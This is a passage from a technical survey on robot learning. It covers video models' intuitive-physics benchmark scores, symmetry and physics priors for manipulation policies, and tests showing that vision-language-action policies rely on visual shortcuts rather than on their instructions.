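|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People (majority of three) | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The models' scores on the main set are the best from several runs with different settings, so they somewhat overstate how well the models perform. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* is the only way to score a model on the held-out set, because Meta keeps the answers private. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% there, or 97 correct pairs out of 172, and random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. People did far better even though they judged each video separately, which is harder than comparing two.

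The models may know some physics despite their low scores. Many processed only 16 frames at a time, and Bordes and colleagues suspect that the test's memory demands explain part of the decline from IntPhys. A model may have learned that hidden objects persist but still fail because it no longer has any record of the object when the camera returns to it.

A newer model did no better on the same test. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that converts the changes in a video into a sequence of symbols and estimates how likely that sequence is. It scored 56.3% on IntPhys 2, the highest figure in the paper's comparison, but the comparison left out V-JEPA 2, which had scored 57.5% a year earlier.

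Other researchers train a small classifier to separate possible from impossible events using a video model's internal features. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, reached 57.9% this way with V-JEPA 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55 to 68% for several models across the four principles. Because the classifiers learn from labelled examples, these figures show how much information the features contain, not whether the model uses it to make predictions. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since Bordes and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the scores from those tests are a poor guide to current models.

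Scores also depend heavily on the testing procedure. Cosmos-4B scored 85.4% on IntPhys in tests by Bordes and colleagues and 99.5% in tests by Baldassarre and colleagues. On GRASP, Baldassarre and colleagues obtained 67 to 73% for two sizes of V-JEPA, while *Time-JEPA* (2026), which used one fixed way of sampling and masking frames, reports 50.7% for the original V-JEPA. A difference of a few points between scores from different papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

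### The right answer for the wrong reason

A model can also pass a test of physics by responding to something other than the physics, just as a robot policy can succeed by using a shortcut. Hristov and colleagues demonstrated this with videos of a simulated ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In the physically possible videos, the ball stops on the platform or falls through the opening. In the impossible ones, it falls through the platform or stops at platform height over the opening.

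V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. It had apparently learned that falling things keep falling, regardless of what was underneath. Hristov and colleagues then counted any error above a threshold as a sign of an impossible event. With possible and impossible events weighted equally, this rule was right 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% of the time on the platform. It wrongly flagged every video in which the ball came to rest on the platform. Someone who tested only the opening would have concluded that the model understood support.

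Xu and Cai trained a small V-JEPA model on head-camera recordings from young children and examined where in the picture its error occurred. They tested an early version of the model on 150 pairs of videos, and it was right on 66 of them when judged by its average error over the whole picture. On 19 of those 66, the error in the region where the violation was visible would have given the wrong answer, so the correct verdict came from other parts of the image. By the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, which makes this less of a concern for the finished model, though its average score still does not show which part of the scene produced it.

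Vision-language models can fail in the opposite way, by relying too much on prior knowledge. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on more than 3,300 problems requiring numerical answers about the physics in a video. The answers often sounded plausible but depended more on memorised knowledge than on the video and text provided. A robot with the same fault might lift a mug with the force suited to a typical one, even though its camera shows that the mug is full.

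### Whether watching is enough

Su and colleagues argue that video alone may not be enough to teach intuitive physics. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of head-camera recordings from three young children, to test whether a child's view teaches more physics than internet video. The model scored 50% on the IntPhys 2 benchmark, the same as chance. A larger V-JEPA 2 model trained on over 1.73 million hours of video scored 52%, and a model trained on only 128 hours of online tutorials scored 54%. Neither using thousands of times more video nor using footage from a child's viewpoint made a noticeable difference.

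Infants may learn physics partly by moving and comparing what they did with what they saw next. A child who pushes a cup off a table knows that the push came first, but a network given a recording of the event has to infer this. Su and colleagues therefore recommend training on data that include a person's or robot's own movements.

Their experiment does not test this recommendation, because none of their models received any actions. As they acknowledge, 472 hours is also far less than a child sees. Baldassarre and colleagues improved their results with more varied video, which is evidence on the other side, though only on the easier IntPhys test. Current networks may also retain too little information to benefit from more video on IntPhys 2, in which case adding actions alone would not solve the problem.

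Hristov and colleagues tested three models that predict what a simulated scene will look like after a given action. The models used the action, since giving them the wrong one increased their error. But changing the colours in the scene also increased their error, even though colour had no effect on how anything moved.

Knowledge from video can still help with control. Baldassarre and colleagues took a smaller version of DINO-world, pretrained on web videos, and trained it further on recordings of actions in three simple simulated tasks. A planner then chose actions using the model's predictions of their results. In the hardest task, pushing a block into place, the planner succeeded in 59.4% of attempts, compared with 46.9% when it used a model trained only on the task recordings. In the two navigation tasks, pretraining on video raised the success rate from 87.1% to 93.8% and from 59.4%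 to 68.7%. The researchers gave the planner its goal, so the model only had to predict what each action would do, not infer what a person wanted.

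## How much ambiguity do built-in geometry and physics remove?

Engineers cannot write down everything a person knows about cups, but they can state exactly how a cup's position changes when someone turns the table. If everything on the table turns by 90 degrees about the robot's base, the correct reaching movement turns by 90 degrees as well. A policy with this property is equivariant. For an observation $x$, a transformation $g$ such as a rotation or a shift, and a policy $\pi$, equivariance means

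$$\pi(g\cdot x) = g\cdot\pi(x)$$

The left side is the policy's action in the transformed scene, and the right side is its action in the original scene, transformed afterwards. An ordinary network has to learn from examples that the two should be equal. Engineers can instead design a network that satisfies the equation whatever its weights are, so training can only produce functions that satisfy it.

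### One demonstration, eight orientations

Suppose the network is equivariant to eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, about a vertical axis through the robot's base. In the only demonstration, the cup is 20 cm in front of the base, at (20, 0), and the hand reaches to that point. If the network reproduces this reach, it must also reach correctly when the cup is at (14.1, 14.1), at (0, 20) and at five other points on the same circle. An ordinary network could fit the demonstration and do anything at the other seven positions.

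One demonstration still provides less information than eight, because it shows only one cup under one lamp. The rotations also don't determine what the robot should do when the cup is 30 cm away. In *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (2026), a policy with rotation symmetry could trace rotated letters but failed on enlarged and mirrored ones. Only a policy with all three symmetries could handle every case.

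Engineers can build a symmetry into the network's layers or average the policy's output over rotated copies of the scene. They can also wrap any existing policy, including a VLA, as *Eq.Bot* (2025) does. The wrapper rotates the scene to a standard orientation, runs the policy, and rotates the action back. Training on rotated copies of the demonstrations (data augmentation) encourages the symmetry but does not guarantee it.

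### When both objects move together

None of this tells the robot whether to follow the cup or the saucer. If someone shifts the whole scene by $t$ centimetres, the cup-and-saucer policy moves the hand to

$$w_1(c+t) + w_2(s+t) = a + (w_1+w_2)\,t$$

If the cup $c$ and the saucer $s$ both shift by $t$, equivariance requires the hand to shift by $t$ too, so $w_1 + w_2$ must equal 1. The demonstrations had already established that. Rotations don't constrain the weights, because if $c$ and $s$ are points on the table, rotating both rotates their weighted sum, whatever the weights. Policies that follow the cup, the saucer or the midpoint are all equivariant, so equivariance doesn't determine which object matters.

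Shift symmetry does save demonstrations. Suppose the policy could also add a constant $b$ to its answer. After one demonstration at 20 cm, a policy that ignores both objects and always goes to 20 cm would fit perfectly. Ruling it out would normally take a second demonstration elsewhere on the table, but shift symmetry rules it out without one.

Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, gives a formula for how much error averaging over rotations can remove. Let $f$ be the trained function, $f^*$ the correct one, which has the symmetry, and $\mathcal{A}f$ the average of $f$ over the rotations. Then

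$$\|f-f^*\|^2 = \|\mathcal{A}f-f^*\|^2 + \|f-\mathcal{A}f\|^2$$

The last term is the part of the error that averaging removes. A policy that follows the saucer is already symmetric, so this term is zero and all of its error remains. The planner that Sevincel trained was nearly symmetric. The asymmetric part of its output was only 1.7% as large as the symmetric part, yet 48.9% of its paths hit an obstacle.

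### Gains from equivariance in manipulation

Built-in symmetry helps considerably when the ambiguity is about pose (position and orientation). *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 demonstrations per task and 50 new test scenes. Diffusion Policy averaged a 28.3% success rate. EquiDiff, a version with built-in rotation symmetry that also works from images, averaged 53.6%. It did better on all ten tasks, with gains from 10 percentage points on threading to 40 on loading a coffee machine.

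*Phase-Conditioned Affordance Fields for SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Policies* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares policies on four tasks that differ in how much the objects' starting poses vary. Each policy again learned from 100 demonstrations. The table gives average success rates, mostly taken from earlier publications. PAF is the paper's new method, and SDP comes from *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (2025).

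| Policy | Built-in symmetry | Objects shifted and turned on the table | Objects also tilted | Wider range of tilts and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | None | 13.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | None | 18.3% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| EquiDiff | Rotation about the vertical | 45.0% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
| SDP | All rotations and shifts | 63.0% | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| PAF | All rotations and shifts | 68.5% | 60.3% | 40.0% |

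EquiDiff lost more than half of its success rate when objects were tilted, a change its symmetry does not cover, while SDP lost less than a quarter. The policies also differ in other ways, including their inputs. Diffusion Policy receives colour images, and SDP receives a point cloud, a set of measured points on visible surfaces. The point cloud alone does not explain SDP's advantage, because DP3 also receives one and performed worst.

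Even SDP's symmetry only describes scenes that rotate or shift as a whole, so it doesn't cover one in which a cup has moved and a rack has not. The two may start in any arrangement, and to hang the cup on the rack, the robot has to move relative to the cup while grasping it and then relative to the rack. Chen and colleagues show that measuring all positions from the gripper, as SDP does, can cancel the movement of at most one object.

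PAF therefore tries to learn which part of the scene matters at each moment. It infers the stage of the task from the recent movements of the arm and gripper, scores every point in the point cloud for relevance, and centres the scene on the high-scoring region. On a real arm, with 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks, it succeeded in 67.0% of attempts, compared with 58.0% for SDP.

The relevance scores come from the demonstrations, because training rewards high scores near where the hand went next. When a cup is on a saucer, both objects are near that place, so both would probably score highly. Chen and colleagues also measured how selective the trained policy was in two simulated tasks, by shifting either the high-scoring points or low-scoring points at least 10 cm from the centre of the relevant region. Moving the relevant points changed the action 1.41 and 1.57 times as much in the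 two tasks, so moving the irrelevant points still had about two thirds of the effect.

### Choosing where to measure from

Engineers can get some of the same benefit without a special network by changing the coordinates. Robot software often records positions relative to a fixed point, such as the robot's base. *Problem Space Transformations for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Behavioural Cloning* (Doshi, Bagatella and Coros, 2024) measures them from the gripper instead. A block 5 cm to the left of the gripper then produces the same numbers anywhere on the table, so a demonstration in one place also applies elsewhere. However, this change can remove information the policy needs about where the gripper is on the table. If the task has a fixed destination, engineers may have to add it to the list of objects whose positions the policy receives.

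A second transformation limits distances, so if an object is further from the hand than a chosen radius, the policy receives its direction but not its true distance. Doshi and colleagues tested both transformations on three simulated tasks, using 100 or 200 demonstrations and placing objects outside the area covered in training. Measuring from the hand alone helped in some cases. Adding the distance limit worked at least as well as either alternative in every task, and sometimes much better.

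A real robot arm had to push a T-shaped block to a target from unfamiliar positions. The ordinary policy moved the block 16% of the way on average. Measuring from the hand reduced this to 12%, and adding the distance limit raised it to 21%. None of the policies came close to solving the task. Each figure comes from 15 attempts with one trained policy, so the differences may be due to chance.

The distance limit assumes that the exact position of distant objects is unimportant. It could stop a policy from relying on how far away a lamp is, but it would not separate the saucer from the cup, because any radius that includes one also includes the other. A radius that is too small removes useful information, and in the block-pushing simulation it made Diffusion Policy perform worse even at familiar positions.

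Sevincel measured the value of a good coordinate system more precisely, with a planner that receives a start and a goal and steers a small sphere between 40 obstacles. Placing the origin halfway between the start and goal, with one axis along the line joining them, raised the share of collision-free paths from 14.6% to 51.1%. A straight line from start to goal avoids collisions 15.6% of the time. These coordinates leave rotation about that line undetermined, and each of three ways of enforcing this remaining symmetry added less than one percentage point.

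Giving the original planner the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle at every point on its path added 40 points, slightly more than using symmetry through the new coordinates had. However, the experiment used a very simple robot, and a standard planner without any learning solved 99.6% of the same problems. The experiment also starts from a known goal, which the demonstrations with the cup and saucer do not provide.

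### Laws of motion and habits from earlier tasks

Physics offers another kind of prior that engineers can state exactly. For a rigid robot arm without friction, the equation of motion is

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = \tau$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint angles and $\tau$ the motor torques. $M$ describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration, $C$ the forces that arise from its motion, and $G$ the effect of gravity. A physics-structured model keeps this form and learns only the unknown quantities, such as the masses. This rules out many predictions that a general network trained on a few recordings could make, such as an arm gaining energy with its motors off.

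Even when a model's physics is correct, its unknown quantities can be ambiguous. Sliding a cup across a table at constant speed takes a force of $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, $m$ the mass and $g$ about 10 m/s². A force of 2 newtons fits a 0.4 kg cup with a friction coefficient of 0.5, but also a 0.8 kg cup with a coefficient of 0.25. Lifting the first takes 4 newtons and lifting the second takes 8, so recordings of constant-speed sliding cannot determine which force the robot needs for lifting. A single lift would reveal the mass. The laws of motion also don't determine the purpose of a movement, since an arm obeys the same equations whether it is reaching for the cup or the saucer.

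A behaviour prior restricts movements more loosely. Engineers train a model on recordings of earlier tasks, and a robot learning a new task by reinforcement learning then tries similar movements first. Urain, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024) describe the usual construction in *Deep Generative Models in Robotics*. The model learns to turn a list of random numbers into an action like those in the recordings, and the robot then uses reinforcement learning to find which numbers produce actions that earn more reward.

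In *APC-RL*, Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork (2026) tested the effect of a prior learned from the wrong task. A simulated point had to reach one of four goals in a maze. With a prior from demonstrations of the same goal, an existing method, PARROT, learned faster than any alternative. With priors from the other goals, its success rate was 0% after 1.5 million steps. PARROT can in principle still produce any action, because it converts numbers to actions reversibly, but in practice it never overcame the prior. A method that penalised departures from the demonstrated actions reached only 7%.

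Rietz and colleagues' method trains an additional policy without a prior. At each step, it favours the policy with the highest expected reward, and all the policies learn from every step. It reached 100% with the mismatched priors after about 500,000 steps. The extra policy is useful because engineers may not recognise a bad prior beforehand. In a simulated kitchen, neither the shape of the earlier movements nor the apparent similarity of the tasks predicted which priors would help. The method depends on a reward, which ordinary behaviour cloning lacks, so cloning has no such signal that a prior is misleading.

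### Writing the goal in logic

Engineers can also use temporal logic to state what the robot must achieve. It combines simple statements with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, includes the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

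A variant called signal temporal logic handles measurements and time limits. If $h$ is the position of the hand in centimetres, the goal of reaching the cup within five seconds could be

$$\Diamond_{[0,5]}\,\big(3-|h-c|\ge 0\big)$$

The diamond means "at some moment in this interval", and the expression in brackets is true when the hand is within 3 cm of the cup. The logic also gives a score for how clearly a movement meets or violates the requirement. If the hand never gets closer than 5 cm, the score is −2.

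This formula names the cup, so it specifies the object to follow, which the demonstrations left unclear. Checking the formula only on the original demonstrations would not remove the ambiguity, because the saucer was under the cup in all of them and a policy that follows the saucer also gets the full score of 3. Engineers have to check the formula in situations where the cup and saucer are separated, either in simulation or with a model checker.

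If the saucer can be up to 10 cm from the cup, and the weights still add up to 1, the requirement allows any $w_2$ between −0.3 and 0.3. Infinitely many policies remain, but all of them bring the hand close enough to the cup. A generic weight penalty, by contrast, selects a single policy without ensuring that it brings the hand close enough.

The robot still has to recognise the object named in the formula, as with the rule about mug handles. Manganaris and colleagues describe a labelling function that determines which statements are true in each state. For a robot with cameras, this function includes a cup detector, which can make mistakes. The formula also permits anything it does not mention, such as knocking over a glass on the way.

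### When the assumed symmetry is wrong

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) distinguishes three ways a built-in symmetry can relate to a task, which *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) illustrates with handwritten digits. If a classifier must give the same answer when an image is turned upside down, that symmetry is correct for a 0 but incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. It is extrinsic for a 4, because an upside-down 4 is not a digit and so lies outside the data. The 2022 paper finds that an extrinsic symmetry may help learning, while an incorrect one always harms it.

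The 2023 paper derives a minimum error for classifiers built with an incorrect symmetry. In the simplest case, the classifier must give the same label to a 6 and its upside-down copy, which is a 9. If both are equally common, it gets at least half of them wrong, however much data it has.

A joint limit can do similar damage to a robot policy. Suppose a robot with the eight-fold symmetry should grip a cup 3 cm from its centre, on the handle side. In one of the eight orientations the arm cannot bend far enough, so the demonstrator grips 3 cm from the centre on the opposite side. An equivariant policy has to use the same offset from the cup in every orientation. If it minimises squared error, it learns the average, 2.25 cm towards the handle. It is then off by 5.25 cm in the difficult orientation and by 0.75 cm in the seven where the symmetry holds. More demonstrations in the same proportions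 would not reduce these errors. A policy that can represent several possible actions, such as Diffusion Policy, would avoid the average but might choose the opposite side one time in eight in every orientation.

Sevincel's method also depends on the choice of coordinates. It suits a planner that controls the hand's position, but not one that plans in joint angles, because rotating the scene does not correspond to any simple change in those angles.

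Gravity breaks any symmetry that tips the scene over, since a full cup on its side needs a different response from an upright one. *Canonical Policy* (2025) compares a policy that is symmetric under all rotations with one that is symmetric only under rotation about the vertical. The vertical-only policy had a slightly higher average success rate over twelve tasks (58.3% against 56.0%) and scored highest of all the methods on six of the nine single-arm tasks. But in Chen and colleagues' comparison, the policy with the larger symmetry did much better when objects started at a tilt. Engineers therefore have to know how the objects will vary before they choose a symmetry.

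With a fixed camera, the built-in symmetry may not match the real one. If the camera views the table from the side, rotating the image by 45 degrees makes the table slope, which the robot will never encounter. The symmetry may still help because it is extrinsic, meaning that it turns real inputs into ones that never occur. Depth sensors cause a milder problem. *EquiForm* (2026) points out that, because of sensor noise, the point cloud of a rotated object is not an exact rotation of the original point cloud.

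One response is to make the symmetry a preference. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) studies this approach in a grid world where added obstacles gradually break a four-fold symmetry, and in simulated arms where collisions and contact with the floor break symmetry. A simple way to do this is to add an unrestricted correction to an equivariant policy and penalise its size. In the example with the joint limit, a weak penalty on the correction would let the policy learn the opposite grip in the one difficult orientation and keep the normal grip in the other seven.

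The policy learns this exception, like other mild preferences, only if a demonstration includes it. Otherwise, policies trained from every seed will attempt the usual grip, which the arm cannot reach in that orientation.

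## Do pretrained features and language supply the missing knowledge?

Unlike a symmetry or the laws of motion, an instruction such as "pick up the cup" can identify the object a robot should follow, if the robot connects the word "cup" to the right part of the image. Vision-language models already make this kind of connection because training on web images and text gives them internal features that separate objects from backgrounds and link those objects to words. Engineers who build VLAs hope that robot training then only has to add the actions, so that the robot would go to the cup even if every demonstration showed the cup on a saucer. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) describe this as the premise behind VLAs and argue that it is less reliable than benchmark scores suggest.

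### From words to movements

*Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to make a vision-language model produce actions. OpenVLA divides the range of each action value into bins, typically 256, and outputs bin numbers the way a language model outputs words. π0 and π0.5 add a second network, the action expert, which receives the pretrained model's features and gradually turns random numbers into a continuous movement.

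An action expert usually starts from random weights and learns only from robot data. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the untrained expert sends back noisy corrections that can damage the vision-language model's pretrained knowledge. π0.5 blocks these corrections with a technique called knowledge insulation. But even if the pretrained features survive, the action expert may learn to choose actions from cues simpler than the instruction's meaning.

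Pretrained features can also favour one solution without ruling out the others. In the cup-and-saucer policy, suppose the pretrained network represents the cup's position three times as strongly as the saucer's, so the policy receives $3c$ and $s$. The smallest weights that fit the demonstrations are then 0.3 and 0.1, and the hand misses the cup by 1 cm when the saucer moves 10 cm. If the network instead represents the saucer's position three times as strongly as the cup's, the hand misses by 9 cm. An instruction could help by making the cup's features stronger, but only if robot training preserves that effect.

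### When the objects or the task change

The standard LIBERO test barely examines any of this, because it repeats the instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals from training and only slightly shifts the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changed one aspect of each task at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the instruction's wording, the surroundings, or the task itself. It ran 50 attempts per task with OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. All three models succeed in more than 90% of attempts on the standard test, but success usually fell to zero or close to it when the positions or the task changed. The main exception was π0.5, which reached 38% on one of the four groups of tasks after the objects had moved.

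In some further tests, the researchers told the robot to put the salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the gripper closed on empty air where the dressing usually stood. Changing the instruction to "xxx" barely affected the movement. These examples come from a single task, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

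Newer methods have recovered only part of the loss. The table shows the success rates that Xu and colleagues report, averaged over the four groups of tasks. In the position test, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In the task test, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. A policy that replays a movement from training fails both tests.

| Policy | Positions changed | Task changed |
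|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, vision-language model protected | 20% | 18% |
| APT, all parts trained together | 27% | 28% |

LangForce trains the policy's actions to depend more strongly on the instruction. It did better than π0.5 when the instruction was new but worse when the objects had moved, so a stronger dependence on language is not enough by itself. APT trains the action expert in two stages.

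### Changes that leave the movement the same

A model can more easily cope with the other changes in LIBERO-PRO without understanding the task. Recolouring a bottle, rewording the instruction or replacing the background changes neither the object's position nor the goal, so a memorised movement can still succeed. Zhou and colleagues therefore attribute most of the models' apparent stability under new wording and object appearances to overfitting.

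LIBERO-Plus, another 2025 extension of LIBERO, includes seven kinds of change. In *Breaking the Vision–Action Shortcut*, Lin, Shailesh and colleagues (2026) trained four policies on the original demonstrations and tested each on all 10,030 altered scenes. FAST-WAM and ImageWAM build on networks that predict video or edit images, while the other two build on vision-language models. The table shows success rates after ordinary training.

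| Change | Could the old movement still work? | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | FAST-WAM | ImageWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | Yes | 87.8% | 93.5% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | Yes | 58.3% | 39.4% | 16.4% | 82.2% |
| Sensor noise | Yes | 79.9% | 49.0% | 37.7% | 96.5% |
| Lighting | Yes | 82.4% | 84.9% | 78.2% | 97.7% |
| Background texture | Yes | 85.3% | 89.8% | 53.7% | 88.3% |
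| Wording of the instruction | Yes | 52.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% | 91.0% |
| Robot's starting position | Often not | 60.7% | 50.7% | 44.5% | 47.8% |
| Layout of objects | Often not | 64.0% | 55.9% | 60.7% | 77.7% |

FAST-WAM's success fell from 97.6% to 16.4% when the camera angle changed, even though nothing on the table had moved. A robot that repeated its training movements without using the image would hardly have been affected, so FAST-WAM's actions clearly depend on the image, but in a way that works only for the original camera angle. "Memorisation", the usual explanation for low scores on these benchmarks, therefore covers at least two faults: using the image too little and using the wrong properties of it.

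*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 kinds of disturbance to seven VLAs, whose success fell from 79–97% to 40–63% on average. Adding distracting text to the instruction almost eliminated success for OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, even at the mildest level, while the other five kept roughly 60 to 73% of their normal success. Text can therefore disrupt a policy's actions even when the policy makes little use of the text's meaning.

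Testing one change at a time also misses some failures. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) applied six changes to the same 400 scenes, separately and then together. With mild changes, the VLA-JEPA policy failed in 13% of the combined tests. In three quarters of these failures, it had succeeded in the same scene under each change alone.

### Why the instruction can become redundant

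A policy can score well on LIBERO without processing language. Sawada and Kasahara tested MINERVA, a network with 0.54 million parameters that receives a task number instead of an instruction. MINERVA succeeded in 93.9% of standard attempts, compared with 96.2% for π0.5, which has about 4.1 billion parameters. The standard test therefore requires a policy to distinguish 40 familiar tasks, but not to understand their instructions.

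Sometimes a policy doesn't even need the task number. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an action $a$, given the images $v$ and the instruction $\ell$, is

$$p(a\mid v,\ell)=p(a\mid v)\,\frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

If each scene in the training data occurs with only one instruction, the scene determines the instruction, so both probabilities in the fraction equal 1 and only $p(a\mid v)$ remains. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore fits the training data as well as one that follows it.

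The tie disappears if the same scene occurs with different instructions. If a cup and a saucer stand 10 cm apart, and the instruction names the cup in half the demonstrations and the saucer in the other half, a policy that ignores the instruction must either aim between them or go to the wrong object half the time. Training then penalises it for not using the language.

Xu and colleagues describe a related imbalance between images and instructions. A demonstration contains many images, each with its own action, but usually only one instruction. Training therefore provides far more examples of how actions depend on images than of how they depend on words. This can lead a policy to rely on vision even when the scene does not fully determine the task.

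### The same demonstrations, different shortcuts

Gerigk and colleagues deliberately created such a tie, using a design from earlier work by Xing and colleagues. They chose two LIBERO tasks in which the robot picks up a bowl from different places, and showed each task from its own camera viewpoint, so the policy could identify the task from either the instruction or the viewpoint. For the test, they swapped the viewpoints and recorded which bowl location the gripper was nearer to when it first closed.

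They also tested a possible remedy called task scrubbing. It works like the adversary that Wen and colleagues used to hide the previous action, except that the extra network tries to identify the task from the image features. The table shows results for the largest difference in viewpoint, averaged over three seeds, first for ordinary training and then with scrubbing.

| Policy | Went for the wrong bowl, viewpoints swapped | Success, viewpoints swapped | Success, familiar viewpoints |
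|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| SmolVLA, older vision-language model | 45% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 37% → 66% |
| SmolVLA, action expert not pretrained | 17% → 0% | 4% → 64% | 34% → 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

After ordinary training, π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint almost every time, but the much smaller SmolVLA never did. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model generally made the problem worse. PaliGemma, which π0 uses, produced the strongest tendency to follow the viewpoint. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general vision-language benchmarks among the models tested, but it led to low success and frequent shortcuts. A capable vision-language model therefore doesn't necessarily produce a policy that follows instructions.

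To trace the cause, the researchers blocked the action expert's access to the images or to the instruction, one layer at a time. In early layers, the image moved the policy's internal state towards the task that matched the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, language largely reversed this shift in later layers, but in the policies that relied on the viewpoint, the correction was weak or went the wrong way. The researchers could also estimate this reliance without running the robot. They gave each policy recorded opening images from one task with the other task's instruction, then compared its internal state with those for the two original tasks. The resulting score closely tracked how often the policy chose the wrong bowl (Kendall correlation 0.83).

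Without scrubbing, SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, never going for the wrong bowl, but it succeeded in only 10% of attempts with swapped viewpoints. Scrubbing raised the success rate to 73%. The image features still contained information about the viewpoint after scrubbing, since a simple classifier trained afterwards could recover the task from them. The researchers suggest that these features kept changing during training, which made the instruction the steadier signal to learn from.

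A less specific penalty, on all attention from actions to images, worked less well. Language then accounted for over 90% of the researchers' measure of influence in every model, but with swapped viewpoints, π0 still went for the wrong bowl in 68% of attempts and succeeded in only 3%. The penalty applies equally to the bowl's position and the camera angle, much as an ordinary weight penalty applies equally to the cup and saucer.

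Scrubbing also worked on a real two-armed robot that had to place a cup on the left or the right. In training, the cup's colour and the background both matched the instruction. When they no longer matched it, scrubbing raised success from 47.5% to 92.5% for SmolVLA and from 0% to 100% for the version with the older vision-language model. These figures come from one trained model per condition.

Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength partly by how well it worked on the swapped tests. An engineer who has not thought of the misleading cue cannot run such a test, and the researchers have no reliable way to set the strength from familiar scenes alone. The method also needs a task label for every demonstration, and they tried it only with pairs of tasks.

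### A word that means a place

A robot can also use the instruction without connecting it to the right object. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) trained policies in simulation to grasp one of five named objects, such as a mug or an orange. At first each object stayed within its own small region of the table. They then enlarged the regions in steps, training a new policy at each step, until every object could appear anywhere. Each row below covers 100 attempts with SmolVLA.

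| Placement of objects | Holding the right object at the end | Grasped anything | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on 35 × 50 cm | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Small regions, familiar pairings of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Small regions, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

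The last two rows are the clearest evidence. The researchers trained a policy with each object in three of the five regions, then tested it with the objects in the remaining two, so the policy had encountered every object and every region but not those combinations. With familiar pairings, the hand always ended near the right object, which would be very unlikely if the policy ignored the instruction. With new pairings, the hand almost never ended near the right object, though it still grasped something in 31 of 100 attempts. The policy had apparently learned to associate the word "mug" with the regions where the mug appeared in training.

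The results with fully random placement are harder to interpret. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the ability to grasp survives better than the ability to choose the right object, but the rate of grasping any object at all also fell from 98% to 12%. SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of attempts even when the table held a single object, so most of the difficulty remained without the need to understand the instruction.

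Success rates stayed low when the number of demonstrations increased from 10,000 to 100,000. SmolVLA's fell from 2% to 1%, and π0.5's rose from 4% to 6%. The researchers trained only π0.5's action expert and kept the rest of the model fixed, so full training might have produced a different result.

### Training the action expert first

Xu and colleagues try to prevent the instruction from becoming redundant by training the action expert in two stages. The expert first learns which movements are plausible in a scene, from images and actions alone, while the vision-language model stays fixed. They then add the instructions, expand the expert with new layers and train the whole policy. In terms of Bayes' rule, the expert learns $p(a\mid v)$ in the first stage and how the instruction should change it in the second.

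The method starts with a policy that ignores language, even though it is meant to prevent that fault. The idea is that an expert that can already move sensibly only has to learn what the words add, whereas an untrained one learns everything at once and ends up relying on visual cues. A simulated pick-and-place test supports this. The three versions below use the same kind of vision-language model but are trained differently.

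| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, all parts together | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, vision-language model protected | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages, all parts together | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

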